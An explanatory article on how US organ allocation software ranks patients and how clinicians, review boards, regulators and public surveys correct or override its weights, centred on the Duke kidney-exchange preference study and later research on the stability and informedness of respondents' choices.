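# How experts and stakeholders correct or override the computer allocation of organs and other scarce medical resources

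## How organs are allocated by computer and who can intervene

Organ allocation means deciding which patient receives a donated organ. In the United States, software ranks the patients who could use each organ from a deceased donor, following criteria written by a national body, and staff then offer the organ in that order. Separate software arranges swaps between living kidney donors. Both systems also rely on people. Surgeons turn organs down, review boards give extra priority to patients whose scores seem too low, and officials rewrite the criteria. An override is any human act that changes what the allocation rule would have done, in one case or in all cases.

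### Too few organs, and many unused

About 100,000 people are on the US transplant list at any time, most of them waiting for a kidney, and surgeons performed just over 49,000 transplants in 2025, according to ABC News' *How the US organ transplant system works and what to ask* (2026). Hart, Schladt and Snyder's *OPTN/SRTR 2024 Annual Data Report*, the statistical yearbook of the US transplant system, counts 167,230 people who were on the list at some point in 2024. In the yearbook's kidney chapter, Lentine, Smith and colleagues report that 3,743 adults died while on the kidney list that year, and another 4,901 came off it because they had become too sick for surgery.

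Yet a large share of the organs that surgeons recover never reach a patient. For kidneys, the share was 29.3% in 2024, up from 18.2% in 2013. Hart and colleagues give 25.1% for pancreases, 11.6% for livers, 11.3% for lungs and 1.9% for hearts. In *The Reality of Kidney Nonuse* (2025), AOPO, the trade body for the regional organisations that recover organs, reports 9,266 unused kidneys.

Some of these kidneys would have served nobody well, but it is hard to say how many. Doctors grade a deceased donor's kidney with the Kidney Donor Profile Index (KDPI), which runs from 0 to 100%. Kidneys with lower scores are expected to work longer. In 2024, hospitals did not use 69.5% of kidneys with a KDPI of 85% or above. Lentine and colleagues found that 63.6% of the kidneys in this range transplanted in 2017–2019 were still working five years later, compared with 85.1% of kidneys with a KDPI below 20%.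 For some patients, a high-KDPI kidney may still be better than dialysis.

Supply has also stopped growing, at least for now. Axios' *Kidney donations dip amid transplant scrutiny* (2026) reported that deceased kidney donors fell from 15,937 in 2024 to 15,274 in 2025, although hospitals made up part of the loss by discarding fewer kidneys.

### The match run

A match run is the ranked list of compatible patients that the computer produces for one donated organ. The regulation *Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, governs the match run and sets the order of events.

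An organ procurement organisation, the regional body that recovers organs from deceased donors, enters the donor's details and runs the match. The software excludes patients at hospitals whose acceptance criteria rule out the donor, then ranks the rest. The procurement organisation offers the organ in ranked order, and an offer counts only once the hospital has all the information it needs to decide. The hospital must accept or refuse within a time limit and record its reasons if it refuses. Even after a hospital accepts, the surgical team decides again when the organ arrives. If they turn it down, the procurement organisation must offer it to someone else.

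An organ without a blood supply deteriorates even on ice. A heart or lung lasts a matter of hours, and a kidney perhaps a day or somewhat more. Each refusal takes time, so the next patient is offered a slightly worse organ, and after enough refusals nobody wants it. Hospitals also differ a great deal in which organs they accept. Syed Ali Husain, a kidney specialist at NYU Langone Health, told ABC News about a large study that found a roughly 16-fold difference between centres in how quickly a patient gets a kidney. Part of that gap comes from surgeons' differing experience with difficult kidneys, so a patient's chances depend on much more than the ranking.

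### Kidney exchange

Living donors may be incompatible with the person they want to help. For example, a woman who wants to give a kidney to her brother may have the wrong blood type. A kidney exchange is a programme in which such pairs swap donors. The woman gives her kidney to a stranger, and the stranger's willing donor gives one to her brother. According to Lentine and colleagues, exchanges supplied 23.4% of US living-donor kidney transplants in 2024, or about 1,500 operations.

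Kidney swaps are arranged as cycles or chains. In a cycle, two or more pairs exchange kidneys in a ring. Surgeons normally operate on everyone in a cycle at the same time, because nobody can force a donor to go ahead once that donor's own relative has received a kidney. This keeps cycles short. A chain starts with an unpaired donor who offers a kidney to anyone. That kidney goes to the patient in one pair, that pair's donor gives to the patient in the next pair, and so on. Chains can run longer because each pair receives a kidney before giving one. If a donor backs out, the chain breaks, but no later pair has given a kidney without receiving one.

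The software compares every compatible combination in the pool and picks the set of non-overlapping cycles and chains with the highest total value. If each transplant counts as 1, this is the set with the most transplants. Suppose the pool holds four pairs, A to D. A and B could swap, or B, C and D could swap in a ring of three. B can take part only once, so the software picks the ring and A's patient keeps waiting. Now suppose A's patient is the only child in the pool, and the programme counts a child's transplant as 2.5. The two-way swap is now worth 3.5 and the ring is worth 3, so the software picks the swap. The child gets a kidney, and the programme performs one fewer transplant. The 2.5 is a priority weight, the number that sets how much a patient attribute or profile counts, and no medical fact determines what it should be.

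### The composite allocation score

Rules for deceased donors' organs contain weights of the same kind. US lung allocation shows them most openly, because it ranks patients by a composite allocation score, a weighted sum of attributes:

score = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Each r is the patient's rating, between 0 and 1, on one attribute, and each w is that attribute's weight. The weights add up to 100. The weights below took effect on 7 May 2026 and come from OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025).

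| Part of the lung score | What earns points | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting-list survival | Short expected survival over the next year without a transplant | 23.61 |
| Post-transplant outcome | Long expected survival over the five years after a transplant | 23.61 |
| Candidate biology | A blood type, antibodies or a height that rule out many donors | 14.17 |
| Patient access | Being under 18 (18.89) or having once donated an organ (4.72) | 23.61 |
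| Placement efficiency | A short distance between the donor's hospital and the patient's | 15 |

The scale that turns a medical fact into a rating matters as much as the weight given to that rating, and the scales are often far from linear. For urgency, the rating is (25^(1 − d/365) − 1)/24, where d is the number of days the patient can expect to live during the next year without a transplant. A patient expected to live half a year gets about 4 of the 23.61 points, while one expected to live three months gets about 10. Anyone who corrects a weight without looking at its scale may get a result they did not intend.

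A patient's score also changes from one donor to the next because it depends partly on the distance between the donor and the patient's hospital. A patient gets 12.75 placement points if that distance is 400 nautical miles, but 3.75 if it is 1,000. The nine-point difference is nearly twice the number of points a patient gets for having previously donated an organ.

### Whose values the weights express

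Doctors can use records to estimate who is likely to die soon, but not to determine how much a child's claim should count against that of a sicker adult. One way to decide this is preference elicitation, which means asking people to choose between cases or rate them so that their priorities can be turned into numbers. Aggregation then combines many people's answers into a single ranking or set of weights.

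Among the US rules in use, only the lung score is based on a documented exercise of this kind, which included a survey of patients, clinicians and the public. Valapour describes how several rounds of preference analysis led to weights of 15% for candidate biology and 20% for patient access. The committee of policy-makers then wanted more analysis of how different weights for urgency, survival and efficiency would affect patients before it set those three. The weight for patient access also changed, and was 25% in the score that hospitals used until May 2026.

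Committees of experts wrote the other rules, basing them mostly on predictions of survival. Dale, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness*, reviewed 127 articles on US allocation and found that each organ's committee had set its own priorities. The liver rules use the Model for End-Stage Liver Disease (MELD), a score computed largely from blood tests, to put the patients in most danger first. The kidney rules give the most weight to how long a patient has had organ failure, but they match the best fifth of kidneys by expected survival, so that long-lasting kidneys go to patients likely to live long. Dale and colleagues object that these scores have been judged mainly on how well they predict, with little scrutiny of whether choosing one variable over another is ethical. Most of the experience with overrides therefore comes from rules in which the public's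 preferences played little part, so applying its lessons to survey-based weights requires some care.

### Who holds which powers

Congress created the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) through the National Organ Transplant Act of 1984, as the Congressional Research Service's *Organ Procurement and Transplantation* recounts. The OPTN writes allocation policy and is a private non-profit body under the Code of Federal Regulations. Transplant surgeons and physicians hold about half the seats on its board, and patients, donors and their families hold at least a quarter. Its committees start policy projects, and the board must consider public comments before adopting a policy.

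The board's allocation policies become enforceable only when the Secretary of Health and Human Services approves them, and the Secretary can direct the OPTN to revise any that conflict with the law. The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA) oversees the OPTN on the Secretary's behalf. Any interested person may send the Secretary a written criticism of a policy, and the policy normally stays in force during the review. In August 2024, HRSA itself sent the OPTN a critical comment about organs that went to patients outside the ranked order, and followed it with a directive. OPTN (2025) describes HRSA's demands, including a compliance plan subject to HRSA's approval.

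Procurement organisations formally have much less freedom. They must follow the match run unless an approved variance applies, according to The Alliance, an association in the donation field. A variance is a time-limited experiment with a different rule. Transplant centres decide which patients to list, which donors to consider and whether to accept a given organ. A Medicare rule in the eCFR, the online edition of the federal code, requires hospitals to tell candidates about donor risks and their right to refuse a transplant. People who authorise a donation may name the recipient, and the ranking then does not apply.

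A section of the same code, eCFR's *Allocation of organs*, governs what the OPTN may write into a policy. Policies must rest on sound medical judgement and seek the best use of donated organs. They must rank patients by medical urgency as far as possible and share organs over as wide an area as feasible, while avoiding waste and futile transplants and keeping placement efficient. These aims can conflict. For example, flying a lung across the country to the sickest patient serves urgency but adds hours of travel. The section gives no formula for the trade-off, so the OPTN has considerable discretion.

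The rule explicitly protects clinical discretion. Every policy must preserve a transplant programme's ability to decline an offer, and when the department issued the rule, it wrote in the Federal Register (1999) that no provision was meant to interfere with the discretion of individual professionals and patients. A neighbouring clause also lets a transplant programme use an organ for any medically suitable patient if the organ would otherwise go unused. That clause does not mention procurement organisations, although their staff decide whom to call next.

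### Four points of intervention

People can first intervene before a rule takes effect, by changing which attributes count and how much. Survey respondents, committee members and the OPTN board all influence these decisions, and any change applies to every patient.

A doctor who thinks a patient's score understates the need for a transplant can request extra priority for that patient, called an exception. Liver cancer is a familiar example, because a patient's blood tests can look fairly good while the tumour grows. For lungs, a review board decides on these requests.

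People can also intervene in the placement of a single organ, usually under time pressure. A centre can refuse the organ for the patient at the top of the list. A procurement organisation can skip the next patient on the match run and give the organ to someone else, which is called out-of-sequence allocation and often breaks OPTN policy. In a kidney exchange, a hospital or a donor can turn down a swap the software proposed.

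Finally, the OPTN or the Secretary can change a rule already in use. The code requires periodic review, and the OPTN must consider whether people already on the list need protection from the change. In an emergency, the board can act first and take public comment later. It did so for lungs in November 2025, after HRSA documented a rise in out-of-sequence allocation since the composite score was introduced. The board raised the weight on placement efficiency from 10% to 15%, hoping that shorter distances would give procurement staff less reason to offer lungs out of sequence. Under the OPTN's resolution, the change expires twelve months after it takes effect unless the board adopts, amends or replaces it.

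## Turning a public survey into priority weights

Committees chose most of the weights now in use. A team based mainly at Duke University instead computed weights from ordinary people's answers to questions. *Adapting a kidney exchange algorithm to align with human values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) describes the whole process for a kidney exchange, from an open question about which patient attributes should count to matching software that used the results. The team had published a first version in 2018. The software ran only on simulated patients, but the study is still useful for seeing where people can correct a weight, because most of its steps are simple enough to check by hand and nearly all of them rest on a choice that a doctor or a patient might have made differently.

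### Choosing the attributes

The researchers recruited respondents in 2016 and 2017 through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They paid 100 people $0.85 each to read a short description of the kidney waiting list and to imagine that a country was writing a new allocation policy. Each person named four attributes that the policy "morally ought to take into account" and four that it ought not to.

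Two researchers independently sorted the answers into categories. They dropped anything the US exchange already considered, such as medical compatibility, and any category that more people rejected than accepted. Race did not survive this step. These categories did:

| Category | Should count | Should not count |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 80 | 10 |
| Health that people see as under the patient's control, such as diet and drug use | 53 | 5 |
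| Other health problems unrelated to the kidneys | 44 | 9 |
| Dependants | 18 | 5 |
| Criminal record | 9 | 4 |
| Expected length and quality of life after surgery | 8 | 1 |
| Contribution to society | 7 | 3 |
| Attitude | 6 | 0 |

Freedman and colleagues kept the top three because mentions then dropped sharply, from 44 to 18. But people listed what came to mind, which is different from what they would accept if asked. The instructions gave age as an example, which the researchers concede probably raised its count. They also suggest that 30 people might have accepted criminal record as a factor if the survey had asked about it directly.

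Dependants are the most debatable omission. Respondents who mentioned them favoured counting them by 18 to 5, but the category was still left out. A patient group that wanted priority for parents of small children would have to object at this stage, because later steps can change an attribute's weight only if the next survey includes it.

### Eight patients and 28 choices

For the second survey, the researchers needed specific patients, so they gave each attribute two values. A patient was 30 or 70 years old. Drinking represented controllable health, at either one drink a month or five a day before diagnosis. The researchers specified the timing because drinking after diagnosis disqualifies a patient from the waiting list. For general health, the patient either had skin cancer in remission or had no other major health problem. Combining these values produced eight patient profiles, which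 can be paired in 28 ways.

A new group of 289 respondents went through all 28 pairs of fictional patients in random order, choosing which patient in each pair should get a single kidney. Half of the respondents saw the two patients in reversed positions on the screen, in case people tended to favour whoever came first. The survey produced 8,092 choices.

Respondents took seven minutes on average, or about 15 seconds per choice, including reading the introduction. The fastest finished in a minute and a half. These times are perhaps long enough for a gut reaction to age and alcohol use, but hardly long enough to think about what a transplant would do for each patient.

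### From choices to scores

To turn the choices into numbers, the researchers used the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical method for ranking players from the results of their matches. Here the "players" are patient profiles, and a profile wins when a respondent chooses it. Each profile i has a score pᵢ, and the model assumes that

probability of choosing i over j = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

The researchers fit the model by finding the scores that make the observed choices most likely. Only the ratios between scores matter, because doubling every score would leave each probability unchanged, so they set the top score to 1.

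Freedman and colleagues give an example with three patients, a, b and c, and 100 respondents for each pair. Suppose 63 people choose a over b, 72 choose a over c, and 58 choose b over c. The fitted scores are 1.00 for a, 0.57 for b and 0.40 for c. The model predicts that 1.00 / (1.00 + 0.57), or 64%, will choose a over b, 71% will choose a over c, and 59% will choose b over c.

Each prediction is off by about one percentage point because no set of scores fits all three results exactly. Odds of 63 to 37 for a over b and 58 to 42 for b over c imply that about 70 people should choose a over c, but 72 did in the example. The model spreads this discrepancy over the three pairs. With eight profiles, it has to fit 28 results using only seven ratios.

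The real survey gave these scores:

| Patient | Share of comparisons won | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 30, light drinker, no other illness | 94.0% | 1.000 |
| 30, light drinker, skin cancer in remission | 76.8% | 0.236 |
| 30, heavy drinker, no other illness | 63.2% | 0.103 |
| 70, light drinker, no other illness | 56.1% | 0.070 |
| 30, heavy drinker, skin cancer in remission | 43.5% | 0.036 |
| 70, light drinker, skin cancer in remission | 36.3% | 0.024 |
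| 70, heavy drinker, no other illness | 23.6% | 0.011 |
| 70, heavy drinker, skin cancer in remission | 6.4% | 0.003 |

Respondents strongly favored younger patients, but they ranked a 70-year-old who drank little and had no other illness above a 30-year-old who drank heavily and had a history of cancer. They also counted heavy drinking against a patient more than they did skin cancer in remission.

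The top score is more than four times the second, which means that about 81% of respondents would choose the first patient over the second. Freedman and colleagues point out that this does not mean saving the first patient is four times as important. The model measures how widely people agree on a choice, not how strongly they feel about it. If every respondent slightly preferred the same patient, the ratio between the two scores would grow without limit, even though nobody thought the difference mattered much.

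### Using the scores only to break ties

Freedman and colleagues gave the scores a deliberately small role. Their software solves the matching problem twice. It first counts every transplant as 1 and finds the largest number of transplants the pool allows, Q. It then solves the problem again using the survey scores:

maximise Σ s(c)·x(c), subject to Σ n(c)·x(c) ≥ Q

Here c is a possible cycle of swaps, and x(c) is 1 if the software picks that cycle and 0 otherwise. n(c) is the number of patients in the cycle, and s(c) is the sum of their scores. Each pair can be in at most one chosen cycle. The condition on the right limits the software to solutions with the maximum number of transplants, so it uses the scores only to choose among those solutions.

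The paper's smallest example has three patient-donor pairs. In one, the patient has blood type A and the donor has type B. In the other two, the patient has type B and the donor has type A. The first pair can swap with either of the others but not both, so Q is 2 and one type B patient has to wait. Ordinary software picks between the two swaps arbitrarily, depending on details of the program.

Suppose one type B patient is 30, drinks little and has had skin cancer, which gives a score of 0.236. The other is 70, drinks little and has no other illness, which gives a score of 0.070. The type A patient gets a kidney either way and adds the same amount to both totals, so the software picks the swap that includes the 30-year-old.

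In a second example, the software must choose between a ring of three and a two-way swap. It always picks the ring, however much the public favours a patient in the swap. Under this rule, the child who counted as 2.5 transplants in the earlier example would have kept waiting. The researchers had good reason to be cautious, because respondents had only compared one patient with one other. Their answers didn't show, for example, whether two patients of one kind should come before three of another.

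Putting numbers first was a value judgement that the researchers made without a vote by respondents. Someone who thinks a very sick child should sometimes come before two adults would have to challenge the structure of the optimisation, because no change to the scores could produce that result.

### What the scores did in simulations

To test the method, Freedman and colleagues simulated an exchange in which pairs join and leave every day. They modelled the patients on the US national exchange where they could, and otherwise on the general US population. Each proposed match had a 50% chance of going ahead, because many real matches fail when a late test shows incompatibility, a surgeon rejects the organ or logistical problems arise. They ran 20 five-year simulations each with ordinary software and with the survey scores.

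Both versions matched about 62% of pairs, so the survey scores prevented few if any transplants. They could have changed the overall rate, because choosing which patients to match now affects who is left to match later. The scores did change who got the transplants. The ordinary software matched every profile at roughly the same rate. With the survey scores, it matched patients with the top profile nearly twice as often as those with the bottom one. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (Freedman, 2020) repeated the comparison with 50 runs, as part of work on a method that preserves disagreement among respondents. The overall rate was again about 62%, and almost every patient with the top profile was matched when the software used the survey scores.

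The change affected almost only pairs with difficult blood types. A type O patient can take only a type O kidney, and a type AB donor can give only to a type AB patient. Among pairs with such a patient or donor, high-scoring patients found matches substantially more often than under ordinary software, and low-scoring patients substantially less often. Other pairs found matches at roughly the same high rates under both versions. They are usually in one of the largest solutions anyway, so a tie-break rarely determines whether they are matched.

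As a result, the survey scores would hardly affect a 70-year-old heavy drinker with type A blood and a type B donor, but the same patient with type O blood could lose a transplant because of them. Respondents could not have foreseen this, because the profiles did not mention blood type. Freedman and colleagues expect the pattern to hold with real patients and a more thorough survey, but take no position on whether it counts for or against using such scores.

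### Correcting the order of patients

The scores measure agreement, so the sizes of the gaps between them are hard to defend. The researchers therefore reran the simulation with evenly spaced numbers in the same order, from 1 for the top profile and 0.999 for the second down to 0.993. The results barely changed. Other sets of numbers that kept the order also made little difference.

The three-pair pool suggests why. When two solutions differ by a single patient, the software chooses the one whose patient scores higher, so a gap of 0.001 leads to the same choice as a gap of 0.7.

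When experts correct the weights, a small difference in the size of the correction can reverse the priority between two groups of patients. Suppose a panel of kidney doctors thinks that the survey gives too low a score to 70-year-olds who drink little and have no other illness. If the panel raises their score by 40%, from 0.070 to 0.098, 30-year-old heavy drinkers still get priority over them, with a score of 0.103. If the panel raises it by 50%, to 0.105, the older patients get priority every time.

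A review panel would therefore do better to discuss who should come before whom, starting with the closest neighbours in the ranking. In this case, the model predicts that about 60% of respondents would choose the younger heavy drinker over the older light drinker, so the doctors would be overruling a fairly narrow majority. Arguing over whether the top profile deserves a score of 1 or 0.5 would be pointless, because it ranks first either way.

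But the sizes of the weights can matter when two equally large solutions differ by more than one patient. Suppose one solution includes the top and bottom profiles, while the other includes the second and third. The first solution wins 1.003 to 0.339 with the survey scores but loses 1.993 to 1.997 with the evenly spaced numbers. Such cases evidently had little influence on the simulations, which ran the matching every day, but an exchange that collects pairs for several months before each run might face more complicated ties.

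### Exchanges that add up their weights

The finding also depends on using the scores only to break ties. The OPTN's exchange instead picks the set of swaps with the highest total value, as in the earlier example of the child. According to OPTN's *Revising Priority Points in Kidney Paired Donation Program* (2019), every match gets 100 base points plus extra points for certain attributes.

For example, a match for a patient who joined the programme as a child earns 100 extra points. Leaving other extras aside, a two-way swap that includes such a patient is worth 300 points, the same as a ring of three adults. If the OPTN raised the bonus to 120, the swap would win and one fewer patient would get a transplant, even though children would still rank below previous organ donors, who earn 150. The same correction would probably have no effect under the Duke method.

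Some of the OPTN's points are large enough to override nearly everything else. Patients whose antibodies rule out almost every donor earn 2,000 points. A patient whose own donor gave a kidney, but who did not receive one in return, earns a million.

Even large weights may have little visible effect. The 2019 rule introduced a sliding scale of points for patients with many antibodies and points for difficult blood types. *An Early Look at the OPTN Kidney Paired Donation Pilot Program* (Booker, Leishman and colleagues, 2021) compared the first four and a half months under the new points with the same period a year earlier. For patients whose antibodies ruled out 98% to 100% of donors, the match rate was 0.52% before and 0.56% after. No change in any group was statistically significant. With only 141 matches under the new rule, the study could easily have missed a real effect. But points can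 only help a patient who has a compatible donor in the pool, and patients with this many antibodies rarely do.

The British scheme is closer to the Duke design. NHSBT, the public body that runs transplant services in the UK, sets out the rules in its policy *Living Donor Kidney Transplantation* (2026). The software first maximises the number of two-way exchanges, counting rings of three in which two of the pairs could swap on their own. Within that limit, it maximises the number of transplants. It then applies two criteria concerning the rings of three, and uses a score for each match to break any remaining ties. A patient gets 50 points for each earlier quarterly run they took part in and up to 50 for antibodies, with fewer points for a good tissue match and for donors of similar age. A group of kidney specialists advising NHSBT drew up the policy, which contains no mention of a public survey.

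### From the study to a working exchange

Freedman and colleagues advised against using their weights in a real exchange, and no exchange is known to have adopted them since. The change log in OPTN's *Policies* runs to November 2025 and lists several amendments to the kidney exchange rules, but none to the priority points. Other US exchanges set their own rules, which the log does not cover.

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) reused the survey data to compare the 289 respondents' choices with those of AI language models. The models' rankings matched the respondents' for the two highest and two lowest profiles. For the profiles in between, many models gave more weight to drinking than to age, while the respondents gave more weight to age.

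In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) object to asking people to choose between two patients, as the Duke survey did. They argue that such questions confuse means with ends, since people ultimately want the whole system to do well, for instance with fewer patients dying while they wait. They instead asked each participant about 40 questions comparing overall results of heart allocation, then used software to search for the policy that best served the combined preferences. Measured by those preferences, current US heart policy achieved 66% of the best result possible with hindsight, and the new policy achieved 95%.

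That comparison somewhat favors the new policy, because it measures the policy against the same preferences the policy was built to satisfy. The objection still applies to the Duke survey. Someone who chose the lighter drinker in 28 quick comparisons did not see the combined effect of those choices, and might have answered differently after learning that type O patients would bear most of the consequences.

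Freedman and colleagues acknowledged that the people on Mechanical Turk may not represent the general population. They wrote that a real exchange would need patients, donors, surgeons and other hospital staff to help set the weights, and that medical experts should also help choose the attributes. They were unsure about the right mix of people, and noted that medical training does not seem especially useful for judging how much it should matter that a patient has small children.

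The attributes would need finer values too, since real patients are not all 30 or 70. But finer values quickly make the survey too long. Five age bands, three levels of drinking and three states of health would make 45 profiles and 990 pairs to compare. One solution is to estimate a weight for each attribute, so that answers about some patients help to score others. Freedman and colleagues also fitted such a model, but their simulations used the scores for whole profiles. A drawback of the simple version is that it assumes heavy drinking counts equally against a 30-year-old and a 70-year-old.

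Whoever sets the priorities should be able to get expert advice, for example on the outlook for someone with skin cancer in remission. Freedman points out in the follow-up that even a perfectly representative sample of the public would lack such knowledge, and suggests looking for ways to let experts correct or moderate the results.

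## Finding what survey respondents did not know

Respondents to the Duke survey had to guess what "skin cancer in remission" meant for a kidney patient's future. Some may have pictured a spot that a doctor removed years ago, and others a disease likely to return and kill the patient. Before experts correct the weight given to a factor like this, they need to find out how much of it rests on such guesses and how much on what people care about, because a doctor can correct the guesses but has no obvious authority over people's values.

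### Facts missing from a short description

Most kinds of skin cancer rarely kill, but melanoma can. Transplant patients also take drugs that suppress the immune system, which makes skin cancer more likely to appear or return. Respondents may not know this, so a survey can state the prognosis. In *Assessing priorities for allocation of donor liver grafts*, Neuberger, Adams and colleagues (1998) asked people in Britain to share four livers among eight patients. They told respondents that every patient had a good chance of living normally for at least ten years after a transplant, unless the description said otherwise. The description of one patient, a pregnant 21-year-old with liver cancer, gave her a one in ten chance of a cure.

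The Duke respondents also had no information about what had damaged the patient's kidneys. They may have judged heavy drinkers harshly because many people associate transplants with alcohol, though that fits livers much better than kidneys. *Who should be prioritized for renal transplantation?* (Clark, Leech and colleagues, 2012) reports advice from medical professionals that alcohol or drug misuse rarely leads to a kidney transplant.

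Even for livers, the public may judge patients with alcohol-related disease more harshly than the medical facts support. When the Oregon Health Services Commission asked the public to rank 714 pairs of illness and treatment, a liver transplant for cirrhosis unrelated to alcohol came 364th, and one for alcohol-related disease came 695th. Yet Neuberger and colleagues noted that the two groups survived about equally well. Up to 80% of those with alcohol-related disease drank again to some degree, but few damaged the new liver. These figures are from the 1990s.

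Blood type and antibodies are harder to convey. A choice between two patients suggests that the patient not chosen just waits for the next kidney, but a patient with type O blood or many antibodies may wait years for another compatible one. Elalouf (2022), in *Israeli Medical Experts' Knowledge, Attitudes, and Preferences in Allocating Donor Organs*, came close to testing this by telling 25 transplant experts each patient's chance of finding another suitable kidney soon. In one pair, a registered organ donor had a 70% chance and an unregistered person had a 30% chance, and 76% of the experts chose the patient with the poorer chance. In an earlier survey of the public by Elalouf, Pliskin and Kogut (2020), *Attitudes, knowledge, and preferences of the Israeli public*, only 36% chose that patient, while 40% preferred the registered donor. Specialists can misjudge blood type too. The OPTN had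 to correct how its lung score accounted for blood type after hospitals had started using the score.

Surveys also tend to leave out the quality of the organ. The Duke respondents chose who should get a kidney but were told nothing about the kidney itself. A high-KDPI kidney might suit a 70-year-old, but a 30-year-old would probably outlive it and need another.

Showing people a quality score does not always help, because they may misread it. In *Learning Social Fairness Preferences from Non-Expert Stakeholder Opinions in Kidney Placement*, Telukunta, Rao and colleagues (2024) analysed how 75 members of the public judged the fairness of software that predicts whether a kidney will be accepted. Respondents saw tables giving the donor's "Kidney Quality" and each patient's "Est. Post Transplant Survival", and lower scores were better on both. In one example, a 24-year-old scored 8 for survival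 and a 78-year-old scored 97, so anyone who took the heading literally would think the older patient had the better outlook. The table also listed each patient's distance from the transplant centre in miles, but not the hours the kidney would spend on ice.

Another difficulty is that patients' attributes are correlated. Survey designers like to vary each attribute independently to separate its effect from the others. In a pilot by Clark and colleagues, this produced a choice between a 70-year-old with severe arthritis and 12 years to live, and a 45-year-old with no other illness and less time to live. The team decided the comparison made no sense and replaced life expectancy with an attribute describing diseases that shorten life.

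Finally, asking people to choose between two patients doesn't show them how a rule affects everyone else on the list. A kidney is slightly more likely to last in a patient whose tissue type matches it better, but a rule based on matching repeatedly passes over patients from ethnic minorities in the UK. They find close matches less often because ethnic minorities there donate fewer organs. The UK reduced the priority for tissue matching in 2006 after concerns about this. In the survey by Clark and colleagues, patients from the white majority valued a better match, while the 96 patients from ethnic minorities gave it no significant weight.

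People can spot such effects if they have time to talk, but a survey of 28 quick choices gives them little chance to do so. For *Public preferences for the allocation of donor organs for transplantation* (2020), Oedingen, Bartling and colleagues held six focus groups with 31 people in Hannover, most of whom knew little about the allocation rules. One participant with no experience of transplantation objected that more urgent or better-matched patients could keep overtaking someone until that person was no longer fit for surgery.

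### How people reason when they explain a choice

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the US public to find out how people get from a patient's details to a decision. Participants imagined sitting on a hospital committee that was writing rules for kidney allocation, and said which attributes should count. They then talked through three pairs of patients. In the first pair, two attributes that the participant considered relevant favored different patients. The other two pairs came from *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), in which many people changed their answers from one session to another.

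Ten of the 20 participants used thresholds or other non-linear rules. One participant thought that losing a parent was an enormous harm whether it happened to one child or two, so it mattered whether a patient had dependants but not how many. A weighted sum that adds the same amount for each child would misrepresent this view, whatever the weight.

Some participants' thresholds came from a fact the interviewers supplied. The interviewers told everyone that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average, and several participants then counted waiting time only when it fell in that range. Without that information, the same people might have given some credit for every year of waiting.

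Four participants changed their minds as they talked. When they had to give reasons, two of them reconsidered whether dependants should matter. Another first dismissed the hours a patient could work after surgery, then used them as a sign of quality of life. Six expressed uncertainty about their judgements, and some people said more information about the patients might change their choice.

The reasons participants gave are especially useful for interpreting the weights on drinking and age. Some participants thought a heavy drinker might not take care of a new kidney, while others held the patient responsible for past behaviour. Evidence about how long kidneys last in former drinkers is relevant to the first reason but has little bearing on the second. Many participants used age to estimate how long a patient would benefit. The weight on age therefore partly reflects expected survival, and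 a rule that also gives points for expected survival would count it twice.

Of the 20 participants, 13 thought AI could be useful in kidney allocation, and 17 wanted caution and substantial human oversight. Counts from so few people don't reliably show how common each way of reasoning is among the public, but they do show that a list of choices can leave out a lot.

### Whether people give the same answer twice

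An expert may attribute an odd answer to ignorance when the respondent would have answered differently the next day. Boerstler and colleagues tested whether people's answers changed by asking them to choose between kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs, including six that appeared in every session with the patients and attributes in a different order. The team ran two studies with different attributes and kept only the people who had answered at least 300 questions, which left 19 of 30 in the first study and 52 of 82 in the second.

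For each repeated pair of patients, the researchers calculated the percentage of a person's answers that went to the patient they chose more often. This figure was about 99% for pairs on which nearly everyone agreed, and averaged between 86% and 88% for the controversial pairs in the second study. Given the reported spread, an average of 86% means that two answers from the same person on different occasions would conflict roughly one time in five. Only five of the 52 people were perfectly consistent on all six pairs.

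People took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice, for example 13.7 seconds against 9.1 on one pair, so carelessness does not seem to explain the inconsistency. They were least consistent when their other answers implied that they gave the two patients nearly equal priority. This is a problem for anyone correcting the weights, because these close calls are the ones that a small correction can reverse.

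*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger follow-up, found similar results. The researchers recruited 1,410 people and analysed the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three sessions. On average, people departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and did so more often when a pair involved more trade-offs. The researchers also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session. Both the answers and the fitted models were relatively unstable for 153 people. When software was trained on a person's own choices, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for this group than for the 147 steadiest people.

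Some changes in how participants answered may be worth taking seriously. Many of the steadier participants relied on fewer attributes as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired, in which case their early answers are the better guide, or they may have been working out what they thought, in which case the later ones are. As Keswani and colleagues point out, researchers can't tell which it was from the choices alone and need to ask participants for their reasons.

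Relying more on consistent answers has not improved predictions much so far. In *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning*, Sheraz, Skorburg and colleagues (2024) gave predictive models a measure of how stable people's choices were. Accuracy rose in some cases and fell in others, by less than one percentage point.

Random inconsistency distorts weights less when they combine many people's answers. It pulls the result of each comparison towards an even split, so it tends to make people appear to agree less than they do, rather than reverse the order of their preferences. But it also means that if the same people are asked again and change a few answers, they have not necessarily learned anything.

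### Where professionals and other groups disagree

Comparing doctors' answers with the public's is one way to look for missing knowledge. Neuberger and colleagues described their eight liver patients to 1,000 members of the public, 200 family doctors and 100 gastroenterologists, 78% of whom sent back usable answers. The public's ranking of the patients had a correlation of 0.88 with the family doctors', where 1 would mean the same order, but only 0.48 with the gastroenterologists'. Although the second figure is imprecise with only eight patients to rank, the groups also chose different criteria. The public put age first, meaning priority for children under five, followed by the outcome of the transplant and time on the list. The gastroenterologists put outcome first, then the likelihood of returning to work or family care, then whether the disease was unrelated to alcohol.

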